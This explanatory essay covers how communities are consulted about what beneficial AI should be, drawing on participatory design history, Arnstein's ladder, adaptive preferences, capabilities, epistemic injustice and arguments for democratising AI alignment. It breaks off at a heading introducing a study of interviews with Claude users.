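# How Communities Are Asked What Beneficial AI Is, and How Power and History Shape the Answers

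## Participatory design and the question of whom AI should benefit

Participatory design is the practice of designing a system together with the people who will use it or live with its effects. It grew out of trade-union projects in Scandinavia in the 1970s. Researchers, companies and public bodies now apply it and related methods to artificial intelligence. They run surveys, votes, focus groups and workshops to learn what people want from AI systems, what they fear and, sometimes, whether they want a given system at all. Any procedure for drawing out what people value, want or fear is called elicitation. Much of this work concerns groups that earlier technologies served badly, which makes it hard to treat "what would benefit people?" as a plain question of fact. Someone also has to choose the participants and the questions, and interpret the answers.

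Several developers have written a rule that their chatbots should refrain from financial, legal or medical advice that could do harm. A company's staff can draft such a rule without consulting anyone else. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, asked people about the same subject. It showed a group of Southeast Asian participants in the United States a conversation in which a chatbot tells a prospective doctoral student from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the software industry rule out a scholarship, because the student is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that an answer like this could put someone off higher education at the first step. A rule based on this concern would look much like the developers' rule, but the participant had in mind the particular harm of a hasty answer to someone for whom the cost of study may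 decide everything. A developer who knew of that harm would probably word the rule differently and would certainly test it differently.

A ruleset is a written list of such principles that a developer uses to train or judge a model's behaviour. Some companies call theirs a constitution or a specification. Rulesets matter because a language model that has only learned to continue text does not yet behave as its developer wants, so it needs further training. Bergman and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. In one, the developer gives the rules to the model itself, or to human labellers who pick whichever answer fits the rules better. In the other, people compare answers without a list of rules and say which they prefer, and training rewards the model for producing more answers like those they chose.

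Company staff mostly write the guidance on how their AI models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models and write that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior". At OpenAI, any employee may propose changes to the equivalent document, the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The company also takes outside comments through feedback forms, published criticism and organised public input exercises, and credits many changes to them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision, which groups the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

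Raters usually follow criteria that someone else has set, so their ratings leave less room for outside views than they may seem to. *Desired behaviors*, a 2025 review of the technical literature, traces the widely used terms "helpful, honest, and harmless" to Anthropic researchers, who chose them in a 2021 paper partly because they were "simple and memorable". Other laboratories adopted the terms with small changes. A community that wanted to influence a chatbot could therefore try to change the rules, the choice of raters or the raters' instructions.

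### Where the idea of participation comes from

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to examine new technology from the workers' side, and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with its leaders and members to do so. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, credit this collaboration with leading to a national agreement that gave unions the right to take part in decisions about workplace computers. Sister projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS) and Denmark (DUE). Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) explain in *User Participation* that the researchers on these projects believed that capital and labour have opposed interests, and that researchers often support the powerful without realising it. They therefore did not expect workers and managers to agree once they sat down together.

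The right to negotiate helped the unions less than they had hoped, because the machines on the market left little room for the kind of work they wanted. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) describes their response, a project called UTOPIA, which from 1981 brought computer scientists together with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design software for laying out newspaper pages. Formal system diagrams proved too abstract for the printers, so the designers made mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for the mouse and the laser printer, and the printers demonstrated their craft by doing it. The vendor ran short of capital before it could finish a commercial product. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation far more often than those in English-speaking countries. Strong unions and favorable laws, such as Sweden's Codetermination Act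 of 1976, probably explain more of this difference than UTOPIA's software, which never went into regular use.

Even in the 1970s, participation had more than one purpose. Bjerknes and Bratteteig quote a list from 1977: to improve the knowledge that goes into a system, to give people realistic expectations and so reduce their resistance, and to increase workplace democracy. A company can want the first two without giving up any power. Large American makers of office technology wanted both, and Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, point out that this kind of participation did not need to benefit the people who took part. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, sees the same change in AI. Methods first meant to empower workers are often used to adapt an existing product, and the people consulted get few chances to question its premise.

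In Latin America the argument was about knowledge. The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda worked alongside peasant organisations, and in April 1977 he convened a meeting on action research in Cartagena. Hall and Suares recall in *Continuing the Cartagena Journey* that nearly 130 delegates attended. This work led to participatory action research, whose aim Rahman and Fals Borda stated in the title of an essay, *Romper el monopolio del conocimiento* ("breaking the monopoly of knowledge"). People who live with a problem help to choose the research question, collect the evidence and interpret it, so that what Fals Borda called people's knowledge meets scientific knowledge on roughly equal terms. This goes further than UTOPIA did, because it opens the research itself to participants. It also depends on long relationships and tends to produce small, custom systems, and Young doubts that it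 transfers easily to companies that sell one model across the world.

Value sensitive design has a less political aim. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, describe it as a way to identify the values of direct and indirect stakeholders and build them into technology. For example, a caseworker who reads a welfare claimant's risk score is a direct stakeholder, while the claimant, who may never see the system, is an indirect one. The method takes more people's values into account, but a designer can follow it faithfully and still make every decision alone.

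Many public consultations on AI draw instead on theories of democracy. Their organisers recruit a random sample of the population, have them discuss the issues, and look for a decision that the wider public could accept as legitimate. Young worries that the people with the most at stake then become a small minority of the participants. The choice of tradition therefore partly determines whom the AI should benefit: a union's members, the community that posed the question, everyone the system affects, or the public at large.

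### Arnstein's ladder

Two projects from the same tradition can give people very different amounts of say. The standard measure is the eight-rung ladder that Sherry Arnstein proposed in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. She defined participation as citizen power, a redistribution of power that lets excluded people help to set goals, share out money and run programmes.

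The bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder is manipulation, where officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support. The next rung is therapy, where organisers try to cure the participants instead of solving the problem. Arnstein's example is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent the child home. He complained to the local community agency, and its board invited him to childcare classes. She calls both rungs non-participation.

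Informing, consultation and placation are degrees of tokenism. Informing is one-way communication from officials to citizens. Consultation means asking for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. At a meeting in New Haven, organisers held a "vote" on their draft plan by asking for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In placation, the powerful give a few residents seats or an advisory role but keep the right to decide.

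Citizens gain power only on the top three rungs. Under partnership, citizens and officials negotiate shared control, and neither side can alter the terms alone. In Philadelphia, residents rewrote the city's application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff, and a say over every plan before it reached the city council. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant voice. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one board seats and prepared the whole plan. Under citizen control, residents govern the programme and negotiate the conditions under which outsiders may change it. No Model City reached citizen control, because councils kept final approval. About fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared power significantly, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the change through angry demands.

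OpenAI's public feedback counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however many changes follow from it, because the company decides which comments to adopt. The STELA focus groups sit on about the same rung, because participants talked and gave ratings but researchers wrote the rules. Arnstein called consultation a legitimate step when combined with other forms of participation. The ladder does not measure whether a project turned out well, and she took seriously the objection that residents might win control of a programme without enough money to make it succeed.

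### Where in a project people can enter

The ladder measures how much power people have, but when they get it also matters. An AI project starts with the choice of a problem, and few projects invite outsiders that early. At the next stage, preparing data, more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped sort the roughly 14 million images of ImageNet, a dataset that became a standard test for image recognition. Birhane and colleagues cite it as a case of very broad participation in which the contributors often went unmentioned in the published results. By contrast, Delgado and colleagues describe collectives of African language researchers that have designed and evaluated systems around their own communities' needs.

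Setting the rules comes after data, and projects like STELA work at this stage. Testing comes next, when outside auditors or affected people look for failures. Deployment then raises questions about who may use the system and how someone can contest its output. Participation often lapses at this point. An evaluation that Arnstein quotes found that Model Cities planners had given "little or no thought" to keeping citizens involved once plans went into effect.

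The last option, available at any stage, is to stop. Writing for the organisation Queer in AI, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rebuilding Trust* that minoritised communities should have a place at every stage and the power "to change or stop harmful development". Researchers use the term refusal when a community decides that nobody should build a system, or decides not to take part.

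People who join a project late have to work within decisions others have already made. Someone who joins at testing can report that a benefits chatbot is rude, but has no obvious way to say that the office needed more staff instead of a chatbot. Framing power is control over which problem is posed, which options are offered and what counts as success. Delgado and colleagues make it one of their main tests of any participatory method, under the heading "what is on the table". When people rank policy options, for instance, technical experts have often fixed the list beforehand, so participants cannot register a preference that isn't on it.

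### How power and history enter the answers

Power and history affect elicitation in two ways. They shape what people say, and they shape how others read and use it.

Arnstein reports that survey after survey in poor neighbourhoods in the 1960s found that mothers most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for, and assumed that a small request stood a better chance. Arnstein suggests that playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free health insurance was possible. The surveys recorded the answers correctly but were a poor guide to what would have helped most. Philosophers call a preference that has shrunk to fit the available options an adaptive preference, though some of these mothers may have wanted more and asked only for what they thought the city would pay for. Past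 disappointment also affects people's answers. One woman told an interviewer that nothing ever came of the questions, except that the surveyor earned three dollars an hour and her washing did not get done.

Standpoint theory develops the idea that hardship can also teach people things that outsiders miss. In Denver, professional planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents replied that the shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

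Denver also shows the second route, since the planners had interpreted the residents' situation without knowing what else the shopkeepers did for them. The project ended well because the planners listened and had the authority to change the plan. Elsewhere, interpretation has served those in charge. Birhane and colleagues note that British colonial administrators in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from this appearance of participation. Critics of AI projects call the modern version participation-washing. Even honest and reasonable interpretation shapes the results. In STELA, two of the researchers reworded participants' remarks as rules, so that a complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became an instruction not to be rude or judgemental.

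All this most affects groups with a history of marginalisation, meaning lasting exclusion from resources, decisions and recognition through law, custom or institutions. Bedford-Stuyvesant, a largely Black district of New York, had 450,000 residents in the 1960s, about as many as Cincinnati. Elected bodies had spoken for its residents throughout, but according to a passage that Arnstein quotes, the district had one high school and got its first member of Congress only in 1968, after a lawsuit.

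The usual remedy is to ask "the community", a term Bergman and colleagues take from sociology. It refers to people whose demographic, economic, cultural, political or emotional ties give them a strong sense of collective identity. A shared place, language or situation can create such ties, and members often dispute who belongs. Women in the United States, one of the four groups in STELA, fit this definition only loosely, and the researchers acknowledge that all four groups are large and varied.

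Members of any such group differ in their views and interests. Arnstein acknowledged this about her "have-nots", and a government study of Model Cities found that the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was little evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the very poor thought. Ashwin and colleagues mention computing projects in rural India that used participatory design and still deepened inequalities of caste and gender. UTOPIA had the same problem. The newspapers also employed typists, nearly all women, who keyed in the journalists' copy and whose jobs the new technology threatened. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of the typists' interests in the work agreements that the project approved, and concluded that the project had supported the printers at the expense of women and unskilled men.

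## Can preferences formed under injustice show what is good for people?

The mothers who asked for tot-lots in the surveys Arnstein described may have wanted little because they had learned to expect little. If so, a city could have built every playground they asked for and still left them badly off. Philosophers and economists have argued since the early 1980s about how often people's preferences adapt in this way and what outsiders may do about it. The dispute matters for AI because developers often judge what is good for people by what those people choose or say they prefer.

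### How a preference adapts

The philosopher Jon Elster named the phenomenon in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). A hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, so he tells himself that they are sour and stops wanting them. Someone sharing out the grapes to satisfy as many wants as possible would then seem to have no reason to give him any. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he would never get any, so citing his lack of interest as the reason for giving him none is circular. Elster directed this argument at utilitarianism, which judges a choice by the total welfare it produces, and especially at versions that measure welfare by satisfied wants.

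Elster's definition covers only the process, an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, regardless of whether the grapes would have been good for the fox. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with deprivation. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Two people in equal hardship may therefore report very different levels of satisfaction, and a government that relies on their reports will do less for the one who has adapted more. Sen concluded that neither happiness nor satisfied desire can be the measure of how well someone's life is going.

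The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be. She counts a preference as adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has led a person not to want something on the list. This makes adaptation easier to spot than in Elster's version, which requires knowing what happened in the person's mind, but anyone who uses her version must first defend a view of what is good for people.

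In AI research the same difficulty arises when developers combine many people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the technical case for doing so to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that each person, and the AI system too, ranks uncertain outcomes consistently enough for a number, called a utility, to represent how much they prefer each one. Assume also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its own utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum:

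U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the utility that the first person attaches to x, and w₁ is the fixed weight that person receives. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, which seem fair but can still undercount a benefit. Suppose the right to a proper hearing would improve two people's lives equally, but one values it at 10 and the other, who gave up on it long ago, values it at 1. The sum is 11 when it should be 20, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

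*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses the adaptive preference argument against the proposal that AI should do whatever a person's behaviour reveals they prefer. Behavioural data are plentiful, and economists have long worked with them. But Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them and have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. He also quotes Sen to show that people who have had little may want less than they are entitled to. A system trained on their behaviour would learn from data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Better information would correct some of people's mistakes, but it may do little to change these preferences because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a preference that has adapted to an oppressive environment need not rest on any factual error.

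### The claimant who asks only for speed

Suppose a benefits office plans to automate its decisions and asks claimants what they want from the new system. One woman asks only for a faster answer. Last year the office stopped her payments by mistake. She appealed, waited for months and heard nothing. A hearing before someone who could reverse the decision would have helped her most, but she does not mention it. An analyst who relies on her answer will make speed the top requirement. A system that learned from her behaviour would also miss her need for a hearing, because she has not appealed since.

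Her answer has several possible explanations. She may have stopped wanting a hearing because it seemed out of reach. She may still want one badly but assume that the office will never provide it. Perhaps her rent is due on Friday and a fair decision next month would come too late, or perhaps she just finds hearings unpleasant. It would help to ask what she would choose if a hearing took one week and the office had to obey the result. If she becomes interested, the problem was the options she had, much as parents in a city's school assignment system can rank only the schools that exist. If she remains uninterested, she may have adapted her wants to what she could get, or she may simply dislike hearings, and one question will not settle which.

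Real claimants seem less willing than this woman to accept automation for the sake of speed. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, asked 987 people in the United States whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle a welfare claim. The program cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. People who answered for themselves accepted, on average, 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. On a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program), current claimants scored about six points lower than everyone else. A second study of 1,462 people in Britain, nearly half of them on the benefit Universal Credit, found almost the same gap, although people there accepted about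 five percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

In Britain, the researchers also told some participants about a procedure for challenging a wrongful rejection. These participants believed they could appeal, but their preferences did not change measurably. People might care about the first decision and regard appeals as a poor substitute. Equally, reading a sentence about appeals in a survey might have little effect on people whose last appeal achieved nothing. Telling these explanations apart would require giving claimants an effective hearing and then asking them again.

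### Who may say that a preference has adapted

Discounting people's preferences as "adapted" to injustice risks paternalism, because a research team could dismiss any answer it dislikes, which would make asking pointless. Robeyns imagines a critic who suspects that Western scholars who pity poor people elsewhere invented the whole problem, and takes the charge seriously enough to look for evidence. Tania Burchardt analysed a survey that follows people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. David Clark reviewed the development literature in 2009 and found only limited support for the idea that poor people's preferences adapt, though he thought the evidence hard to interpret. The pattern Burchardt found across a generation is enough to make a policymaker suspicious of what a deprived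 group asks for, but it does not show which teenagers left school because they had lowered their ambitions and which left for other reasons.

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to answer both sides in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book mainly about development projects for poor women. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that do not support flourishing, and probably would not have formed under better ones. Elsewhere she words the last condition differently, saying that people might give up the preference after examining it and experiencing better conditions. This wording is more useful in practice because a conversation or a pilot project can test whether they do. Unlike Elster, Khader does not require the preference to be unconscious or irrational.

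Most of Khader's advice is about cases where outsiders wrongly conclude that injustice has distorted someone's preferences. They may attribute a choice to a person's attitudes when it reflects her bad options. For example, an analyst might decide that a benefits claimant does not care about fairness when the office has never offered her a fair hearing. Outsiders may also overlook a forced trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her both her income and her physical safety. Finally, they may see deprivation where someone is living well in a different way. A claimant who would rather settle a dispute through a trusted community worker than before a tribunal may not be deprived of anything.

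Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are objectively better for people than others, and she keeps her version vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it. A practitioner who suspects adaptation first talks with the people concerned to understand what the preference does to their lives. If the practitioner still suspects it, they look together for a way to change things. Khader argues that this is not paternalistic because the people themselves help set the aims and choose the means. Robeyns cites a project in which Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township. In the benefits office, a facilitator who followed Khader would ask what happened to the last appeal, describe how hearings work where they work well, and let the claimants decide whether to demand one, rather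 than quietly adding a hearing to the claimant's list.

In the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the reviewer praises her account of these mistakes but is less convinced by her definition. The reviewer asks why we should say anything is wrong with a woman's preferences if she makes a sensible choice from bad options. Harriet Baber similarly explains such cases as rational choice under constraint, according to *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women*. For the office, this is partly a disagreement about labels, since everyone agrees that it should offer better options. But if Baber is right, the claimant will use a good hearing as soon as one exists, whereas if Sen is right, she may keep ignoring it, and the office will need to do more than announce it. Khader concedes that people who really do not want to flourish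 remain a hard case.

Discussion carries its own risk. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology to argue that asking people for their preferences also helps to form them. In one well-known experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when researchers gave its survival rates than when they gave the equivalent death rates. A facilitator who spends an hour describing good hearings may therefore lead people to want a hearing, as she expected they would. Recording people's views before and after the discussion would at least let others judge how much she had influenced them.

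### Capabilities as a yardstick

Khader's method requires some idea of flourishing, as does any claim that a person wants too little. Sen and Nussbaum offer one in the capabilities approach. Functionings are the things a person may value doing or being, such as eating well or holding a job, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve one. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Judging people's lives by their capabilities leaves them free to decline what they do not want, and it does not depend on how satisfied they say they are. The approach inspired the United Nations Human Development Index, which was meant to shift attention away from national income alone.

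In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) apply the capability approach to "AI for social good", a label researchers give to projects in fields from healthcare to conservation. They object that hardly anyone defines "good", and that a project can pass as good by raising the average benefit while making some people worse off. They propose calling a project good only if it takes concrete steps to give every member of the affected community more real freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. For example, predictive policing software might protect residents from robbery by sending more officers to their district. But if the officers treat some residents more harshly than others, the software also takes freedoms away from those residents, a loss that the robbery rate doesn't measure.

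Following earlier work on technology and ethics, Bondi and colleagues explain that a capability depends on a person's own characteristics, the resources available to her, and the wider social and material environment. In the benefits example, a claimant who wants to contest a decision must be able to understand the letter, which is partly a matter of skill. She also needs time, a telephone and perhaps an adviser, as well as an official or tribunal with the authority to overrule the system. A chatbot that explains the letter in plain language would help her understand it but would not provide anyone with that authority. An evaluation that measured only whether claimants liked the chatbot would probably miss this.

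Someone still has to choose which capabilities count. Nussbaum uses a fixed list. Bondi and colleagues prefer consensus within the affected community, arguing that a project can be for social good only if it responds to that community's values. They would consult every group of stakeholders, give special attention to the most vulnerable, pay people for their time, and let community representatives end the project. But Robeyns points out that a group that has learned to aim low may leave out capabilities it considers unattainable. Claimants in the benefits office, for example, might leave the right to a hearing off their list. Robeyns also sees a problem with measuring opportunities instead of results. A claimant who has the right to appeal but believes it is not meant for people like her will look like someone who freely chose not to use it.

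Bondi and colleagues do limit what a community can decide. They imagine a majority that votes for a heavily polluting factory beside a river, over the objections of the people who live at the site. The majority may not take away those people's basic entitlements to improve overall welfare, because each person's capabilities matter for their own sake. This seems right, but a rule that overrides the vote cannot itself come from the vote, so the approach relies on a short fixed list of entitlements after all. Gabriel gives some reason not to worry much about that. He thinks that people disagree less about the core of human well-being, such as health, security, education and self-worth, than about most moral questions, and that capability measures have won some acceptance across cultures. But he also thinks that appealing to interests leaves open how to trade one person's interests against another's,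 and whether animals and future generations count.

A workable compromise would be to fix a short list of minimum requirements in advance and let the community decide everything else. The list could include the ability to contest a decision that stops one's income, whether or not claimants ask for it. Claimants would then decide how hearings should run, how to weigh speed against accuracy, and whether they want a chatbot at all. How short the list should be is a matter of judgement, and every addition leaves the community less to decide.

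### Whom the organisers believe

An elicitation can also fail because its organisers do not take in what people know. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that this can wrong people "in their capacity as knowers", and distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the shared concepts a person needs to understand or explain an important part of her experience, because people like her have had little part in shaping those concepts. Fricker's best-known example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

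Both can occur in a consultation without anyone meaning harm. A claimant might tell the benefits office's workshop that the system stops payments whenever someone's shifts vary from week to week, and the note-taker might write "some participants feel the system is unfair to shift workers". When a caseworker makes the same point an hour later, the note-taker records it as a fault for the engineers to fix. The office has lost a useful bug report from the claimant, and if the difference comes from a prejudice about people on benefits, the claimant has also suffered testimonial injustice.

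Suppose several claimants struggle to describe what the system has done to them. They no longer take odd jobs, they put off opening letters, and one says she feels watched even in the supermarket. The feedback form offers the categories speed, accuracy and privacy, so the facilitator ticks privacy. But the claimants are describing life under a suspicion they can never finally answer, not a data leak, and neither they nor the form has a word for it. With more time and an open question, the group might find one. Sometimes a community already has its own word and only the organisers do not know it, which is simpler to remedy because they can ask what it means and write it down.

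Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language model training. When developers ask many raters whether an answer is harmful and count every judgement equally, a majority that does not recognise, say, an antisemitic allusion will outvote the few who do. They write that this uniform aggregation may be a form of epistemic injustice, and that a model trained on the result will go on to cause harm. The minority can be outvoted even if they express themselves clearly, because the procedure treats their knowledge as a matter of taste.

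### Standpoint theory and its critics

Standpoint theorists have studied why people on the receiving end of injustice might know more about it since the early 1980s, when Nancy Hartsock applied to women's position the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism better than owners can. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) describes the theory's main claims, which are that what people can know depends partly on their social position, and that people with less power can come to know more than people with more power about some subjects, above all the workings of their own oppression.

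Patricia Hill Collins, a sociologist, explained the advantage through the idea of the "outsider within". Black women who worked as domestic servants in white American households had to understand their employers' view of the world to keep their jobs. They also had their own view, and could notice where the two did not match. Their employers had no need to understand them. The philosopher Sandra Harding stressed that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically, usually together, about what they have lived through, and do not receive one automatically with an identity. She recommended starting research from marginalised lives because they prompt questions that do not occur to others. The Denver residents in Arnstein's account did something like this when they explained to the planners why they used expensive shops.

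If Harding is right, a ten-minute survey of a marginalised group will collect its members' opinions but very little of their standpoint. A consultation would need to give people time to compare their experiences and work out what causes them, as a series of sessions in the Netherlands later aimed to do.

In a 2023 article, *Is there an epistemic advantage to being oppressed?*, Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people can have an advantage because they tend to have more of the relevant experiences and stronger reasons to think about them. A wealthy person could in principle catch up by listening, reading and paying attention. Dror mostly rejects the stronger view that living through oppression gives people knowledge nobody else can have, but he makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what the experience feels like. He adds that if powerful people could not know about oppression,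 nobody could blame them for their ignorance, but we often can blame them because they could find out.

Walter and Mossner defend the stronger view with an argument about emotion. A woman who receives a sexist compliment may feel uneasy, although she has learned that she should feel flattered. The philosopher Alison Jaggar called such reactions "outlaw emotions". The unease is evidence that something is wrong, and she can feel it before she has any argument or concept to support it. Walter and Mossner argue that some of this knowledge is wholly emotional, so detached reasoning cannot fully reproduce it and people in dominant positions cannot obtain it. This claim goes further than Dror's exception, but the difference may matter little in practice. A designer who can never know what it is like to live under suspicion can still learn from claimants that the suspicion exists, what triggers it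 and which letters make it worse.

In a rare test of this, Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. In Britain, where correct predictions earned money, claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one point on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI program by about four points. This pattern fits Collins's argument, since people on benefits have to deal with the majority's views, while the majority rarely has to deal with theirs. But the effect is small, and in the American study, which offered no payment, both groups guessed wrongly. The British study also found no credible evidence that non-claimants did better if they had received other benefits in the past or knew current claimants, so knowing claimants may not be enough to understand their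 views.

On Dror's view, belonging to a group is only a rough sign of having had the relevant experiences. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a blog post on the Cardiff University site that builds on his article, accepts that group membership is still worth using as a sign when organisers cannot observe those experiences. It also cites the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's distinction between elite members of an oppressed group and the rest. For example, a lawyer from a minority group who sits on a company's advisory panel may never have claimed benefits. To learn how an automated benefits system fails, organisers would do better to recruit people whose payments it has stopped, whatever their background, and then check which groups are missing.

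Some researchers wonder whether asking people is necessary. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might judge almost impartially, because its training text contains the viewpoints of countless people and it has no social position to protect. He offers this "view from everywhere" as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that the model has never been hungry or humiliated and that what it has learned depends on which texts its makers selected. Standpoint theorists would add that many people have never written down what they know about, for example, dealing with a benefits office. People who have adapted to their circumstances, or lacked the words for them, will leave the same gaps in their writing as in their answers.

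### Two reasons for asking

The last two sections support one reason for asking communities, which is that they know things others do not. Another is that people may be entitled to a say in rules that govern them, whether or not they know best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise both reasons when they consider giving more weight to the raters whom a harm affects most directly. They write that one could defend this on moral grounds or because such people tend to be better informed, citing Dror for the latter point. The two reasons are easy to confuse because they often support the same procedure, but they can support different ones when a community gets something wrong.

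Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the reasons for letting affected people, rather than experts in ethics, decide what rules an AI system should follow. The knowledge argument has two forms. The first is that people usually know what is good for them better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum reply that voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests, and that showing experts may be biased is not enough, since the public may be biased too. The second form relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two options, and each has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of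 101 about 98 per cent.

Adaptation can reverse this result. If a shared history has taught everyone in a group to expect too little, their answers have a common cause and so are not independent. Each person may also be more likely to be wrong than right about what would help. If each of 101 people had a 40 per cent chance of being right and voted independently, the majority would pick the right option only about 2 per cent of the time. Asking more people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, while making the organisers more confident in its answer. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, while many supporters of democratic methods start from doubt about whether moral questions have one.

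That doubt gives more support to the entitlement argument. If someone could prove which rules were right, the proof might justify imposing them. Since nobody can, and reasonable people disagree, the rules may have to be justified by the consent of those affected. Steingrüber and Baum think the argument works best as an objection to coercion, meaning that whoever sets the rules restricts what users are free to do. They give the example of an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. It does not coerce its owner if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, but it might if everyone had to use it to buy food. By this test, coercion is a much greater concern with a benefits system than with a chatbot that has several competitors, because a claimant cannot take her claim elsewhere.

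Even there the argument has gaps. Someone may reasonably object to the rules of a vote or discussion as well. People who disagree deeply may settle only on principles too general to guide a system. Experts might also find their own justification, for example by scoring each option under several moral theories, weighting the scores by how plausible each theory is, and choosing the option with the highest total. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public should decide alone. In one arrangement they mention, affected people supply the considerations that matter, and experts add any that are missing or veto particular ones. But an expert veto is hard to reconcile with an entitlement to decide, and Steingrüber and Baum leave open how to combine the two.

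If claimants give an answer that looks mistaken, such as a request for speed alone, what the benefits office should do depends on why it asked them. If it asked for their knowledge, it can treat their answer as evidence and give it less weight if appeal statistics and other sources conflict with it. It should give the answer a great deal of weight on what claimants have seen for themselves, such as how long the telephone queue is, and less on what they could not have seen, such as how hearings work in another country. If it asked because they are entitled to a say, they keep that say even if they are mistaken, just as a badly informed voter keeps her vote. The office may argue with them, provide information and ask again, but then it should do as they decide. It should still provide the hearings that basic fairness requires, since nobody has to use them.

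Preferences that conflict with other people's rights need different treatment. Claimants might agree, for example, that the office should check recent migrants for fraud before anyone else. This preference is weak evidence, because they learn little from dealing with the office about how honest migrants are. Gabriel warns against automatically counting such preferences, because they concern how the world should treat someone else. The claimants' right to a say doesn't strengthen their case much either. If they deserve a say because the rules bind them, so do the migrants, who would be bound more tightly and may not have been consulted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the parties negotiate standards that the office could justify to each of them on grounds that none could reasonably reject. They admit that the parties may never agree, and suggest falling back on what the parties would accept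 in a fair negotiation. In most AI projects, the developer will have to work out what that is.

The difference between consulting people for their knowledge and consulting them because they are entitled to decide is clearest when they refuse. Suppose the claimants know the facts and understand that the automated system would pay most of them sooner, but vote against it because they want a person to decide. An office that consulted them only for their knowledge could still go ahead if it had good evidence that they would be better off, but one that recognised their entitlement would have to stop, at least for those who voted no. If a third of the claimants wanted the quicker payments, the office could offer both routes. Some claimants would have to live with a choice that others had made for them only if the office could not afford both.

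## Surveys and mass interviews about hopes and fears

A survey can reach tens of thousands of people where a workshop reaches twenty, but the people filling it in usually can't ask what a question means or object to it, as a claimant at a workshop can. In late 2025 Anthropic ran two studies on this scale within weeks of each other. In one, an AI system interviewed Claude users around the world. In the other, a polling company gave Americans lists of answers to choose from. The results differed a good deal, and much of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic asked.

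### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

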